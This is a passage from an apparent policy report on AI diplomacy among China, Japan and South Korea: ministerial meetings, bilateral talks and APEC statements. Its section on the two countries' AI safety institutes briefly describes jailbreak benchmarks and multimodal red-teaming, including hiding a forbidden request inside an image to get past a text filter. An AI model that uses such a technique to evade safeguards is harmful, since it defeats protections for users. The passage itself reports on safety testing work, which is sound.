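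A regular calendar probably helped too. The health ministers have met almost every year since 2007, and by December 2024 they had assigned the 2025 meeting to South Korea, according to the Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat. Nobody had to propose a meeting in the middle of the dispute, and cancelling it would have been conspicuous. The finance ministers have also met every year since at least 2022, and the environment ministers held 26 meetings between 1999 and 2025, but the ICT ministers have never kept to a regular calendar for long. Scheduled meetings can still be disrupted, and Beijing asked to postpone the culture ministers' meeting less than a week before it was due to take place.

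A clearer difference between the culture and health meetings is who hosted them. China was hosting the culture meeting, so it could postpone it without declining another country's invitation. South Korea was hosting the health meeting, and to stop it China would have had to refuse Seoul, with which it had no such dispute. South Korea also chaired the finance meeting, which was held in a third country. But South Korea was due to host the ICT meeting too, so a willing host is not enough when a meeting has no regular date and its timing depends on the leaders' summit.

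Another reason may be that China sent only a director-general, which let it take part in the work without giving Japan a meeting between ministers. It did something similar in Manila, where an agriculture minister replaced the premier. This would have been harder in Macau because China was the host, and its culture minister would normally have received the Japanese one.

The health ministers' agreement shows that the dispute did not freeze all three-way cooperation on AI. The reason their meeting succeeded is unclear, because its mild subject, yearly schedule and South Korean host could each explain it. The finance meeting was also held yearly and chaired by South Korea, so comparing the two does little to separate these explanations. Both meetings are weak evidence of how the three governments would handle more contentious AI subjects. The health ministries agreed on how AI might help patients,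 but did not have to decide who may buy advanced chips or how to test a powerful model for dangerous abilities.

The 19th health meeting would be a better test, because the subject and the calendar stay the same while the host changes from South Korea to China. Health officials from all three countries were in Malaysia in September 2026 for an ASEAN Plus Three meeting that a Chinese vice minister co-chaired. *刘金峰副主任率团出席第10届中国东盟卫生部长会、第11届东盟与中日韩卫生部长会* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 法治日报, lists the South Korean and Cambodian delegations among those the vice minister talked to, but not the Japanese one. The list is incomplete, so he may have spoken to the Japanese delegation too. The health ministers met in December in 2019, 2023, 2024 and 2025, so China could still host them before the year ends. That meeting would also be the natural occasion for the three ministries to report what experience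 of AI they have shared since Seoul.

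## Two-way channels: Seoul with Beijing, Tokyo with Seoul

South Korea held government talks on technology with both China and Japan in 2026, while the leaders of China and Japan held none with each other. South Korea's cooperation on AI went further with Japan than with China. The South Korean and Japanese foreign ministries began regular AI consultations in February, and in October researchers from the two countries' AI safety institutes spent two days comparing how they test models. With China, South Korea revived a ministers' dialogue on ICT, at which the Chinese minister suggested exploring a channel for exchanges on AI.

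### South Korea and China: a revived dialogue

South Korea's science and ICT ministry, MSIT, signed two memorandums during President Lee Jae Myung's state visit to China in January 2026, according to 박 in *과기정통부, 中과 과학기술·디지털 기술 MOU 체결*. The memorandum with China's science ministry provides for joint research and exchanges of researchers on global problems such as climate change. The other, with China's industry ministry, MIIT, covers spreading digital technology and making it accessible to everyone. 박's summary of the memorandums does not mention AI. The ministries planned two follow-up meetings for 2026, a joint science committee in Seoul and an ICT dialogue in Beijing.

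The ICT dialogue on 24 August 2026 was the fifth in a series that had lapsed after 2018. Li Lecheng, China's minister of industry and information technology, met Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's science minister and a deputy prime minister. They discussed next-generation ICT, digital inclusion and radio spectrum policy, and signed minutes afterwards, the South Korean news agency Newspim reported.

Li made three suggestions, according to MIIT's statement as reported by Global Times (2026). He first suggested improving long-term communication channels and exploring setting up exchange mechanisms for advanced technologies such as AI. He also proposed working together on international standards and digital rules, and carrying out joint research with industry. The AI suggestion was tentative, since Li proposed only to explore a mechanism, and the statement does not mention safety or testing. The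 digital rules could include rules for AI, but he did not name any.

Bae called the meeting a new starting point and said he hoped the two governments would keep their policy channels running regularly. The Chinese statement records no response from him to the suggestion on AI. South Korea's account, which 华侨网's *时隔8年，中韩重启信息通信合作部级战略对话* (2026) relays from the news agency Yonhap, describes an exchange of plans for next-generation ICT and an agreement to cooperate on radio spectrum, but does not mention AI. The AI mechanism is therefore a Chinese proposal that South Korea is not known to have accepted, much like the innovation centre Li Qiang announced in 2024.

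A semi-official science and technology dialogue followed in Seoul on 28 October. *한중 AI혁신 자원 한자리에… '2026 한중 과학기술 미래대화' 개최* (주, 2026) reports that about 120 people from government, business, universities and the media attended, and that one of the two round tables dealt with cooperation in the age of AI. A Chinese state publishing group and the newspaper Seoul Shinmun organised the event, with guidance from the Chinese embassy. Speakers discussed bringing research to market and combining Chinese manufacturing with South Korean components. Outside the hall, Chinese companies showed a humanoid robot and a stringless guitar. The event resembled a trade promotion more than an expert discussion of AI risks, but this account comes from the Chinese organiser's own magazine, and the organiser had reason to stress business.

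### Two accounts of the November meeting

Foreign ministers Wang Yi and Cho Hyun met in Beijing on 13 November 2026, five days before Lee was to see Xi Jinping at the APEC summit. In the Chinese account, Wang called for more cooperation in AI, biomedicine, low-carbon development and the "silver economy", meaning goods and services for older people (Global Times' *China, South Korea eye closer ties during FM talks* (2026)). South Korea's statement emphasised North Korea's nuclear weapons, the Yellow Sea and progress in free trade talks. It did not mention cooperation on AI, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Differing accounts of ministers' meeting highlight Korea's, China's priorities* pointed out.

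China's account left out North Korea and the Yellow Sea structures that Seoul objects to, Newspim reported, but it included an assurance from Cho about Taiwan that South Korea's statement left out.

Seoul's alliance with the United States may help explain its silence on AI. Two days after the Beijing meeting, Vice Foreign Minister Kim Jina attended a San Francisco gathering of Pax Silica, a group of like-minded governments that cooperate on AI and economic security. There she signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies, according to The Korea Times' *Senior S. Korean, US diplomats discuss AI cooperation, strategic investment* (2026). The United States and Japan signed it too. Announcing AI cooperation with China that same weekend would have been awkward for Seoul. A senior South Korean official told reporters that Wang and Cho had not discussed supply chains for semiconductors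 or rare earths, the subjects most likely to worry Washington.

This explanation is incomplete, because Lee spoke openly about AI cooperation with China a few days later, despite the declaration in San Francisco. On 18 November he told South Koreans living in China that the two countries intended to build "mutually beneficial cooperation models" in AI, renewable energy and biotechnology, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee urges APEC action on supply chains, critical minerals*. In August, China's foreign ministry had also reported that Cho himself hoped for deeper cooperation on AI (*Wang Yi Holds Talks with ROK Foreign Minister Cho Hyun*, 2026).

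A more mundane explanation is that Wang had said nothing new. Xi had listed AI, biopharmaceuticals, green industries and the silver economy when he met Lee in November 2025, according to Global Times' *Xi calls on China, S.Korea to strengthen strategic communication*. China's list was familiar and the ministers had agreed on nothing in it, so South Korean diplomats had little reason to report it, especially when their own public wanted to know about North Korea.

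Both explanations are probably partly true. Seoul is willing to discuss AI as a business opportunity in China, but its known accounts of the August dialogue and the November meeting do not describe AI as a joint project of the two governments. Xi asked for more when he met Lee on 18 November, calling for a "collaborative ecosystem" for AI and other emerging industries. According to the Chinese report, Lee talked about trade, investment and supply chains in his reply (Global Times' *Xi calls for steady, sound development of China-ROK ties* (2026)).

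### Japan and South Korea: diplomats, ministries and defence

Japan and South Korea built up their AI talks in steps. In September 2025 their leaders agreed to reconvene a joint science committee that had last met in 2009. The committee met in Tokyo that November and discussed AI, space, quantum technology and biotechnology (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓、AI協議の2回目をソウルで開催 総務・経産・文科などの関係者も出席*). In January 2026 Lee and Takaichi agreed to look for practical projects through working-level talks, according to KBS World.

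The South Korean and Japanese foreign ministries held their first working-level talks on AI in Tokyo on 5 February 2026. Shin Dong-min, who heads the AI diplomacy division at South Korea's ministry, met Akira Kadomoto, who heads an economic diplomacy division at Japan's. They compared national policies and discussed AI for robots and machines, as well as cooperating on AI in the United Nations, the G20, APEC and other forums. They agreed to meet regularly, according to *The First ROK-Japan Foreign Ministries’ AI Working Level Meeting Held* (2026), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

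Three weeks later, on 27 February, the Japanese and South Korean ICT ministries held their second ICT Policy Forum in Seoul. Ryu Je-myung, a South Korean vice minister, and his Japanese counterpart, Takuo Imagawa, had 75 minutes to cover AI, technical standards, cybersecurity and an introduction to companies that wanted to enter each other's markets. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reported that the two sides agreed to promote cooperation further. The South Korean ministry said the two countries would expand their work on AI, with a focus on global governance, and called for collaboration on 6G standards (The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds 2nd Korea-Japan ICT Policy Forum*).

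The diplomats met again in Seoul on 21 October 2026 and brought other ministries with them. Japan sent officials responsible for communications, industry and science, while South Korea also included its culture ministry and its presidential AI council. They discussed an environment for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which is almost the wording of the leaders' 2024 declaration. They then discussed how to respond to the most advanced models, how to govern AI safety and security, and how to work with third countries, none of which the declaration covers. The Japanese announcement names no joint project and no date for the next round, according to 春夏冬. The wider attendance still matters because diplomats can agree on wording by themselves, but a project on testing or standards needs the ministries that would pay for it and carry it out.

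Japan and South Korea are still discussing defence cooperation on AI. After defence ministers Ahn Gyu-back and Shinjiro Koizumi met in Seoul on 28 June 2026, *Korea, Japan defense chiefs agree to cooperate on AI* (Park Ji-won, 2026) reported a pledge to develop the technology together. However, the joint statement quoted in the article commits the ministers only to "continuing discussions" on cooperation in advanced technology, including AI. *South Korea, Japan reaffirm denuclearisation goal, closer defence ties* (News, 2026) traces the subject back to the ministers' talks in 2025. In January 2026 they agreed to raise the level of their cooperation on AI and unmanned weapons, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported, citing Reuters. None of these accounts describes a weapon, a budget or a timetable. In June the ministers also agreed to strengthen three-way defence cooperation with the United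 States, which makes it harder to bring China into related technical work.

The city governments of Seoul and Tokyo also work together on AI. Following an agreement in April, nineteen of their officials met online on 28 August 2026 to discuss using AI in public administration and teaching residents about AI (The Korea Times' *Seoul, Tokyo deepen AI cooperation through digital administration* (2026)).

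### What the safety institutes worked on

The Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes held their first bilateral technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026. Thirty researchers and engineers took part, according to the Japanese institute's notice, as reported in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026). Japan had founded its institute in February 2024. South Korea founded its own that November, according to Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI*. Both belong to an international network of such institutes.

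On the first day the institutes explained their work and goals. The South Koreans presented their policy research and their evaluations of models and systems. The Japanese described trials with businesses in health care and robotics, and work on data and conformity assessment (checking whether a product meets a standard).

The second day dealt more closely with testing. The Japanese side presented JAI-Trust, a project to build benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with rules for scoring the answers) for generative AI used in Japan. Its eight groups cover:

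- bias
- harm from conversations with AI
- false information
- risks specific to particular fields
- "jailbreaks", which trick a model into ignoring its safeguards
- leaks of information
- AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves
- security

The two sides then discussed how to evaluate models across languages and cultures. Most large models learn mainly from English text, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Korean. A translated English test may also miss insults and stereotypes that any Japanese reader would recognise, so each country has to write many of its own questions. The institutes can still share methods for choosing questions, checking translations and deciding whether an answer is harmful.

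South Korea's researchers also introduced their work on multimodal red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers against a model that handles images or sound as well as text. For example, a tester might write a forbidden request inside a picture to see whether it gets past a filter designed for typed messages. The Japanese institute has published its own guide to red-teaming, but its detailed example is a text system that looks up documents before answering, so South Korean experience could help it cover images and sound. The notice does not describe the South Korean methods or any results.

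This was real technical work, though at an early stage. The institutes compared methods but did not announce any joint model testing, and the notice mentions no signed agreement or plan. The South Korean institute has discussed more dangerous subjects with the United States. Over four days in January 2026, about 30 of its researchers and 11 American officials and experts examined how AI could help people obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to Korea AISI's *[워크숍 업데이트] 인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026). The meeting followed up on a workshop in California five months earlier.

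### Japan and China

There is much less to report about Japan and China. Japan's foreign ministry describes AI partnerships with India, France, ASEAN and the countries of Central Asia, all begun or expanded since August 2025. 春夏冬's summary of these partnerships does not include China, but the ministry presents them as work with allies and like-minded countries, so a dialogue with Beijing might not be listed among them even if one existed. The summary also does not cover contacts among universities or private experts.

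China and Japan's clearest recent contacts on AI were at three-way meetings in South Korea. Their health ministers agreed on a text about AI in medicine in December 2025, and their telecommunications engineers discussed AI in mobile networks in Busan in January 2026. China has tied talks between the two countries' leaders to Takaichi's remark on Taiwan, which makes a new high-profile dialogue on AI unlikely for now. It has not stopped all contact between officials, so quieter talks remain possible.

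| | Government talks that cover AI | What they have agreed on AI | Technical work on safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan and South Korea | Two consultations led by the foreign ministries and an ICT forum in 2026; defence ministers' talks | To keep consulting regularly; no joint project announced | One workshop that compared test methods |
| South Korea and China | ICT ministers, foreign ministers and presidents in 2026 | Nothing specific known; China has proposed an exchange mechanism | None known |
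| Japan and China | No two-way channel identified | Nothing known outside three-way texts | None known |

### Do two-way talks lead to three-way ones?

Supporters of two-way talks can argue that they preserve the working contacts that three-way talks would need. MSIT runs the ICT talks with both neighbours and was due to host the next three-way ICT ministers' meeting in 2026. Its officials have recently heard both governments' plans for next-generation networks and discussed international standards with both. If the leaders' summit could go ahead, MSIT could draft an agenda quickly.

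The dates are also evidence that two-way talks do not crowd out three-way ones. Japan and South Korea started their ICT Policy Forum in December 2023, with both ministers present (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Results of the First meeting of “Japan-Korea ICT Policy Forum”*, 2023). Their directors-general met in Seoul a year later (*Results of the meeting of “Japan-Korea ICT Policy Forum at Director General-level”*, 2024), and the three-way meeting in Suzhou took place four months after that. South Korea's ICT dialogue with China and the three-way meeting both lapsed after 2018 and resumed within 16 months of each other. If one had been a substitute for the other, the South Korean and Chinese ministers should have met more often while the three-way meetings were suspended. Both channels seem to have depended on political relations instead.

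The case that two-way talks are replacing three-way ones rests mainly on events in 2026. MSIT held talks with Japan in February and with China in August, but there is no known report that it brought the two together. The two sets of talks also increasingly cover different subjects. Japanese and South Korean officials discuss the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of rich democracies began in 2023 and to which China does not belong. They also discuss defence and how to approach developing countries, where China offers its own technology. Officials used to settling such matters between two governments may see little point in a slower forum with a third that would object to some of them. Li's proposed AI mechanism would also be two-way.

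The evidence on general ICT policy weakly favours the first view. The three-way ICT meeting stalled along with the leaders' summit, and two-way talks partly filled the gap but did not cause it. On safety, two-way talks have not replaced three-way testing, since the three governments had never tested models together. They have not built towards three-way work either, as neither the workshop nor the AI consultations is known to have produced a proposal that includes China.

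Testing across languages would be a sensible area to try. Chinese researchers also need tests that work outside English, and a method for checking translations is not sensitive. South Korea could propose an exchange on such methods at the next ICT ministers' meeting without asking anyone to share test results. China's internet regulator or a research institute would have to join, because MIIT does not approve chatbots.

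### South Korea between the two

Only South Korea's leader is holding formal talks with both of the other countries. This gives Seoul an unusual view of what each would accept, and Cho has offered to help them find common ground. But Beijing treats Seoul as more than a go-between. On 20 August 2026, four days before the ICT dialogue, Wang told South Korea's national security adviser, Wi Sung-lac, that he hoped the country would show "genuine strategic autonomy" and avoid taking sides. He also warned against a revival of Japanese militarism, according to *Wang Yi Holds Strategic Dialogue with ROK National Security Adviser Wi Sung-lac* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Wi replied that South Korea wanted compatible relations with different countries.

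South Korea has so far kept its AI relations with Japan and China compatible by discussing different subjects with each. It discusses safety and defence with Japan, and markets, networks and industry with China. This protects secrets and lets South Korea benefit from both relationships, but it also means that the officials who talk to Beijing have little to do with the researchers who test models. To act as a go-between on AI safety, South Korea would have to connect the two groups and get Tokyo's consent before passing on anything learned from the Japanese institute.

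Both channels also depend on who governs in Seoul. Under Yoon Suk Yeol, relations with Tokyo improved while those with Beijing worsened, as The Straits Times' *China's top diplomat calls for expanding cooperation* notes. Lee has repaired relations with Beijing while maintaining those with Tokyo. A later president could let either relationship weaken. Neither set of technology talks has a published date for its next round yet.

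## APEC and ASEAN Plus Three: AI texts that all three accept

China, Japan and South Korea still agree on texts about AI in larger forums, mainly APEC (Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation), whose 21 member economies also include the United States. APEC's digital ministers adopted a statement on AI in South Korea in August 2025 and another in China in July 2026, and its leaders adopted a five-year AI plan in between. These texts are broader than anything the three governments have written on AI by themselves, but they are voluntary. ASEAN Plus Three has produced much less, and neither of its last two summits adopted a statement on AI.

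### Who went to Incheon and Chengdu

APEC held its first Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting in Incheon, South Korea, on 4 August 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Minister Baek Kyunghoon* calls it the inaugural meeting of APEC ministers in this field. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of APEC Digital AI Ministerial Meeting (TELMIN11)* (2025) counts it as the eleventh in a telecommunications series that had lapsed after 2015. South Korea in effect revived that series and added AI to its name.

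Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's science and ICT minister, chaired the meeting. Japan sent Takuo Imagawa, the vice minister who had led its delegation in Suzhou four months earlier. Known accounts do not identify the head of China's delegation.

Li Lecheng, China's minister of industry and information technology, chaired the second meeting, held in Chengdu on 23 July 2026. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung led South Korea's delegation, according to *한국, APEC서 '포용적 AI 전환' 제안* (김, 2026). Japan sent Imagawa again, so its dispute with Beijing, by then more than eight months old, did not lower the rank of its delegate.

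In Chengdu, Imagawa held separate meetings with a Vietnamese minister and with American and Indonesian officials. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of APEC Digital AI Ministerial Meeting (TELMIN12)* (2026) lists no such meeting with China or South Korea. This is only weak evidence that Japan and China avoided each other, because the ministry also listed no meeting with a Chinese official in Incheon, three months before the dispute began.

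### The two statements side by side

The table compares the Incheon statement, published by APEC (2025), with the Chengdu statement, published by APEC (2026).

| Subject | Incheon, 2025 | Chengdu, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety and security | "risk management strategies" against "a range of digital threats" | Concern about data breaches, online scams and "deliberate misuse of AI" |
| Trust | More work on "trust, safety, fairness and confidence" | Privacy, consumer confidence and more accountability from industry |
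| Standards | No mention | Voluntary sharing of best practices on "technical standards" |
| Skills | Lifelong learning and a "human-centered approach" to the workforce | AI literacy for the public and for policymakers; vocational training |
| Access | Bridging "digital divides within and between economies" | Better networks in rural and remote areas; voluntary sharing of technology |
| Open-source AI | No mention | Support for projects with "strong security assurance" |

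The passage on open source is the clearest addition. China had an obvious interest in promoting open source, since its industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-source models, the most of any country, according to Global Times' *Participants stress need to ensure tech dividends benefit all Asia-Pacific economies* (2026).

The ministers qualified their support, however. They praised "trusted" open-source approaches, asked for security checks during development and use, and said projects should respect data protection and intellectual property. A Chinese company offering a model abroad and a government refusing it out of distrust can therefore both cite this paragraph of the Chengdu statement.

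Ministers similarly qualified the passage on sharing technology. They encouraged economies to share AI knowledge and technologies, but only voluntarily and "on mutually acceptable terms". A poorer economy cannot use this passage to demand a model or its training methods, and a company that owns them can still set a price or decline.

The Chengdu statement devotes only two words to standards, in a list of seven subjects on which governments might exchange best practices. The ministers did not name a standard or ask anyone to write one. They gave much more attention to online scams, expressing "deep concern", the strongest language in either statement, and describing the damage to people's savings and to confidence in digital business.

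The Chengdu statement omits some of the Incheon wording. In 2025 the ministers wanted strategies to protect "business, individuals and workers", and they listed fairness among their aims. The Chengdu statement mentions neither workers nor fairness. The ministers also dropped the call for energy-efficient data infrastructure. They kept a sentence about data flows and trust in digital transactions word for word, but moved it from the part on safety to the part on connectivity.

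"Safe" and "safety" occur four times in the Incheon statement and once in the Chengdu one. The decline began before the chair changed. "Safety" does not appear in the AI plan that APEC's leaders adopted in November 2025, when South Korea was still chair. The plan repeats the Incheon ministers' list of "safety, security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability" but leaves out "safety".

No public record shows who wanted the word removed. The United States is a plausible candidate, since it opposes international regulation of AI and any APEC text needs its consent. The change matters less in Chinese than in Japanese or Korean, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security.

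### What each government made of Chengdu

Global Times reported that Li described one result of the meeting as a deeper commitment to "risk management and safety". The wording of the Chengdu statement doesn't support him very well, because "risk management" is one of the phrases the ministers dropped. It is more specific than the Incheon statement about scams and misuse, but the ministers did not promise to test models or set limits on them.

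Li's ministry went further at a press conference afterwards. It spoke of mutual recognition of standards, which would let a product approved in one economy enter another without a second approval. It also proposed joint risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said it would work with others to make AI safer, more reliable and more controllable, according to SESEC's *China Hosts 2026 APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (2026). The agreed statement does not include any of these proposals or the word "controllable".

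Imagawa instead stressed the need for rules to achieve "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" and promoted the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, much as he had in Incheon. Neither statement mentions the Hiroshima process or calls for international rules on AI, so Japan accepted both without its main request.

Ryu focused on industry. He presented South Korea's plans for "physical AI" in factories, farms, logistics and care work, and for an "AI highway" linking advanced chips, data and new mobile networks, 김 reported. He also proposed narrowing the AI gap between richer and poorer economies.

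The three governments thus had different priorities. The statement accommodates most of what China and South Korea wanted on industry and access, but does less to meet Japan's wish for rules.

### From Gyeongju to Shenzhen

APEC's leaders adopted their AI plan in Gyeongju, South Korea, at their meeting on 31 October and 1 November 2025. *APEC Artificial Intelligence (AI) Initiative (2026-2030)*, published by APEC (2025), has three goals: helping economies adopt AI, building skills, and attracting investment in data centres, networks and power supplies. President Lee Jae Myung called it the first joint vision for AI in APEC's history, according to KBS World's *APEC Leaders Pledge Cooperation on AI*.

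Most of its measures are voluntary. For example, the leaders encourage each economy to review its "AI readiness and impact". In such a review, which APEC does not grade, a government might count its computing centres and trained engineers, consider which jobs are likely to change, and then choose its own priorities.

The follow-up requirements are the firmest part. Two APEC groups of officials, one on the digital economy and one on telecommunications, must review progress at a joint meeting every year, with a final review in 2030. The 2024 declaration by the three countries' leaders had no such arrangement for AI.

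At the Gyeongju meeting, Xi Jinping promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that could set governance rules, while Washington rejected AI regulation by international bodies, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The plan does not mention the proposed organisation. The leaders acknowledge "different approaches" to AI policy in the plan, and the ministers repeated that phrase in Chengdu.

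On 24 July 2026, the day after the ministers met in Chengdu, China hosted a separate forum on AI there. It ended with a *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region*, also published by APEC (2026). The participants repeated the passage on open source almost word for word and praised "market-oriented and innovation-driven" policies. They also committed to holding policy dialogues on AI at the full meetings of APEC's digital economy group, a modest promise that outsiders can check.

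China then sought a text on AI from the leaders. APEC (2026) announced that China had proposed outcomes on several subjects, including AI and the digital economy, at a meeting of senior officials in Dalian in August. By the start of the Shenzhen summit week in November, the proposal had become a statement on how the digital economy and AI could improve human well-being. It also covered the risks of unsafe development and wider digital divides, according to the Egyptian news site Elbalad News (2026).

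APEC leaders met in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026 and adopted the Shenzhen Outlook. The outcome on AI regulation was a disappointment for China. The leaders merely commended APEC's efforts to advance discussions, such as the AI plan, according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026). They also endorsed a separate statement on "emerging technologies for employment", according to City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026).

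Accounts differ on whether the Shenzhen texts name AI. TASS's *APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime* quotes the leaders' warning in English against "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies". 聯合新聞網's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026) summarises that sentence in Chinese and includes AI. The Russian magazine Profile (2026), summarising the version on the Kremlin's website, also mentions AI when describing the separate statement.

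Disagreement over terminology may explain this. The night before the Outlook was adopted, Taiwan's delegation said governments still disagreed about terms including "AI" and "SI", 聯合新聞網 reported. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US President Donald Trump prefers. The phrase "emerging technologies" would have let the leaders avoid choosing among the disputed terms. The delegation cautioned against treating the disagreement simply as a contest between Washington and Beijing.

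Trump also disagreed on substance, telling the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit*. He accepted that its "bad elements" needed careful management. His position was compatible with a text on misuse and jobs but not with common rules.

### ASEAN Plus Three and the East Asia Summit

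ASEAN Plus Three is closer than APEC to the three-way format because China, Japan and South Korea are its only members from outside ASEAN, but its leaders have chosen subjects other than AI. At the October 2025 summit in Kuala Lumpur, they adopted a joint statement on economic and financial cooperation, according to Anews' *China, Japan, South Korea hold joint summit with ASEAN* (2025). In Manila on 17 November 2026, the participating governments adopted one statement on maritime trade and logistics and another on energy and food security, according to The Korea Times' *Lee urges stronger ASEAN+3 role as regional shocks spread* (2026).

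Two days earlier, the Southeast Asian governments had adopted their own declaration on helping small businesses use AI, including voluntary checks of how ready those businesses are, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth*. They also worked on AI separately with China and with Japan.

At a summit on 16 November, China and ASEAN named 2027 their Year of AI cooperation. Global Times' *China-ASEAN Summit yields progress on FTA, AI co-op* (2026) describes projects already under way, including a Chinese and Vietnamese platform for detecting disease early and another that helps farmers in Laos and Cambodia. The next day, Takaichi made AI and digital connectivity one of three pillars of Japan's cooperation with ASEAN, according to Anews' *ASEAN, Japan hold 29th summit in Manila, pledge stronger cooperation* (2026). HeadTopics' *ASEAN adopts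 online scam principles, DEFA signed as Marcos hands chairship* reported that she also announced a partnership to deal with threats from AI.

China and Japan made competing offers within about a day of each other. Each gains more influence and credit from its own programme than from a shared one, so both have a reason to leave AI out of ASEAN Plus Three. Southeast Asian governments can accept both offers. However, Vietnam's prime minister, Le Minh Hung, suggested linking the separate programmes with ASEAN Plus Three and with three-way cooperation, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnamese PM proposes three priorities to strengthen ASEAN+3 cooperation*. The group's members could consider this when their current work plan ends in 2027.

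The East Asia Summit brings together the 11 ASEAN members, China, Japan, South Korea and five other countries, including the United States, Russia and India. Its foreign ministers met in Manila on 23 July 2026, the same day the digital ministers met in Chengdu. The chair's statement supported developing AI, strengthening its governance and improving digital skills, according to SunStar's *EAS backs open trade, digital economy amid global tensions* (2026). A chair's statement commits members less than a joint text does because the host issues it.

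In their joint declaration of 17 November, the leaders called for regional cooperation on AI and other technologies and for a safe, secure and accessible digital environment, according to ETV Bharat's *India, Other EAS Nations Reaffirm Commitment To Maritime Security, Freedom Of Navigation* (2026). The declaration is mainly about other matters, especially maritime security, but China and Japan accepted the same words on AI at leaders' level during their dispute.

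### Why agreement is easier in a larger group

The most obvious reason all three governments accept these texts is that they create no legal duties. APEC's wording about different approaches also lets China keep its filing system for chatbots and Japan keep a law without penalties. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because three-way declarations are not binding either, and the three leaders still cannot meet to adopt one.

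APEC also has ways of keeping political disputes out of its joint texts. In Incheon, some delegations raised the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. South Korea recorded this in a separate chair's statement, published by APEC (2025), along with other members' view that APEC was not a forum for resolving security issues. Taiwan takes part in APEC under the name "Chinese Taipei", so Japan and China can attend the same meetings as its delegates without changing their positions on Taiwan.

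The larger membership of these forums also makes it easier for the three governments to accept a shared text. At a three-way meeting, any handshake or joint text is a statement about relations between Japan and China. In Chengdu, Imagawa joined a text that 21 economies accepted, and he had other officials to meet. Takaichi and Xi could both attend the Shenzhen summit without holding formal talks, but a Trilateral Summit would be almost impossible without them.

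The United States is a member of APEC, so Japan and South Korea can accept an APEC text knowing that their ally has accepted it too. Neither then has to explain to Washington why it is working with China on AI. But the United States can also block anything that resembles regulation, which probably makes the agreed text weaker.

Whether a separate AI text exists seems to depend mostly on whether the host wants one. South Korea wanted an AI plan in 2025 and China wanted to build on it in 2026, and each controlled APEC's agenda for its year as host. ASEAN Plus Three, like APEC, is large, voluntary and meets regularly, but its summits under Malaysian and Philippine chairs put finance, food and energy first. American membership could also explain the difference, because the United States belongs to APEC and the East Asia Summit but not to ASEAN Plus Three. There are too few cases to separate the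 two explanations.

A host can only do so much to secure an agreed text. Financial News (2025) reports that negotiators in Gyeongju finished the main declaration only on the morning Lee announced it, partly because of differences between the United States and China. In Shenzhen, China controlled the agenda but got much less on AI than it had proposed.

### Money and follow-up

A sceptic could fairly object that a government loses nothing by "encouraging" other governments to share best practices. If the texts matter, they should lead to projects, spending or work by officials that would not have happened otherwise.

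Little of the money that has followed is clearly for AI. In Shenzhen, Xi announced 20 million dollars for APEC cooperation, a research centre on the Asia-Pacific community, and new bodies for subjects including digital technology and cross-border data, according to 韓 (2026), in *APEC深圳峰會閉幕 領導人就亞太共同體建設提出「深圳展望」*. None of the 20 million dollars is specifically for AI, and divided equally it would come to less than one million dollars for each economy. In Chengdu, Eduardo Pedrosa, who heads APEC's secretariat, mentioned a smaller Chinese fund that supports the use of AI for sustainability and greener development, but Global Times gives no amount.

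South Korea promised an Asia-Pacific AI Center to train people and share information. The other leaders only "acknowledge" it in the Gyeongju plan, under which South Korea will pay for the centre and run it independently. In Chengdu, Ryu also described a plan for a "Global AI Hub" that would involve international organisations, development banks and companies. 김's account includes no budget or opening date for the hub.

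A single government controls each of these projects. China chooses how to spend its fund and South Korea will decide whom its centre trains, without needing approval from each other or from Japan. The projects may help poorer economies adopt AI, but they do not require the three governments to work together, and none is known to involve testing models for dangerous behaviour.

The sceptic's argument is weaker on follow-up by officials. In Incheon the ministers endorsed South Korea's work on an AI plan and expected it by the end of the year. The leaders adopted it three months later. China kept the plan when it took over the chair. Its ministers' meeting referred to the plan, and the leaders commended work on it when they met in Shenzhen. The ministers have agreed to meet again in Vietnam in 2027. By contrast, nobody had the job of arranging another three-way meeting after the one in Suzhou.

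The yearly reviews could show whether this continuity has practical results. Officials would need to report how many economies have assessed their readiness for AI, what training they have paid for and who received it. Officials are due to include progress on the plan in the digital economy group's annual report, which gives China, Japan and South Korea a regular chance to compare their work even when they hold no three-way meeting.

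## The AI summits and the military AI summits: who signed what

China, Japan and South Korea have agreed less often at summits on AI and its risks than in APEC. Two series of these summits have run since 2023, one mainly about civilian AI and the other about military AI. Governments issued eight main texts at them, none legally binding. Japan and South Korea endorsed all eight, but China endorsed only four. Most of the detailed work on AI safety grew out of a May 2024 meeting in Seoul whose texts China did not endorse.

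### Bletchley Park, 2023

Britain hosted the first civilian AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. China, Japan and South Korea are among the 28 countries listed, with the European Union, in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023).

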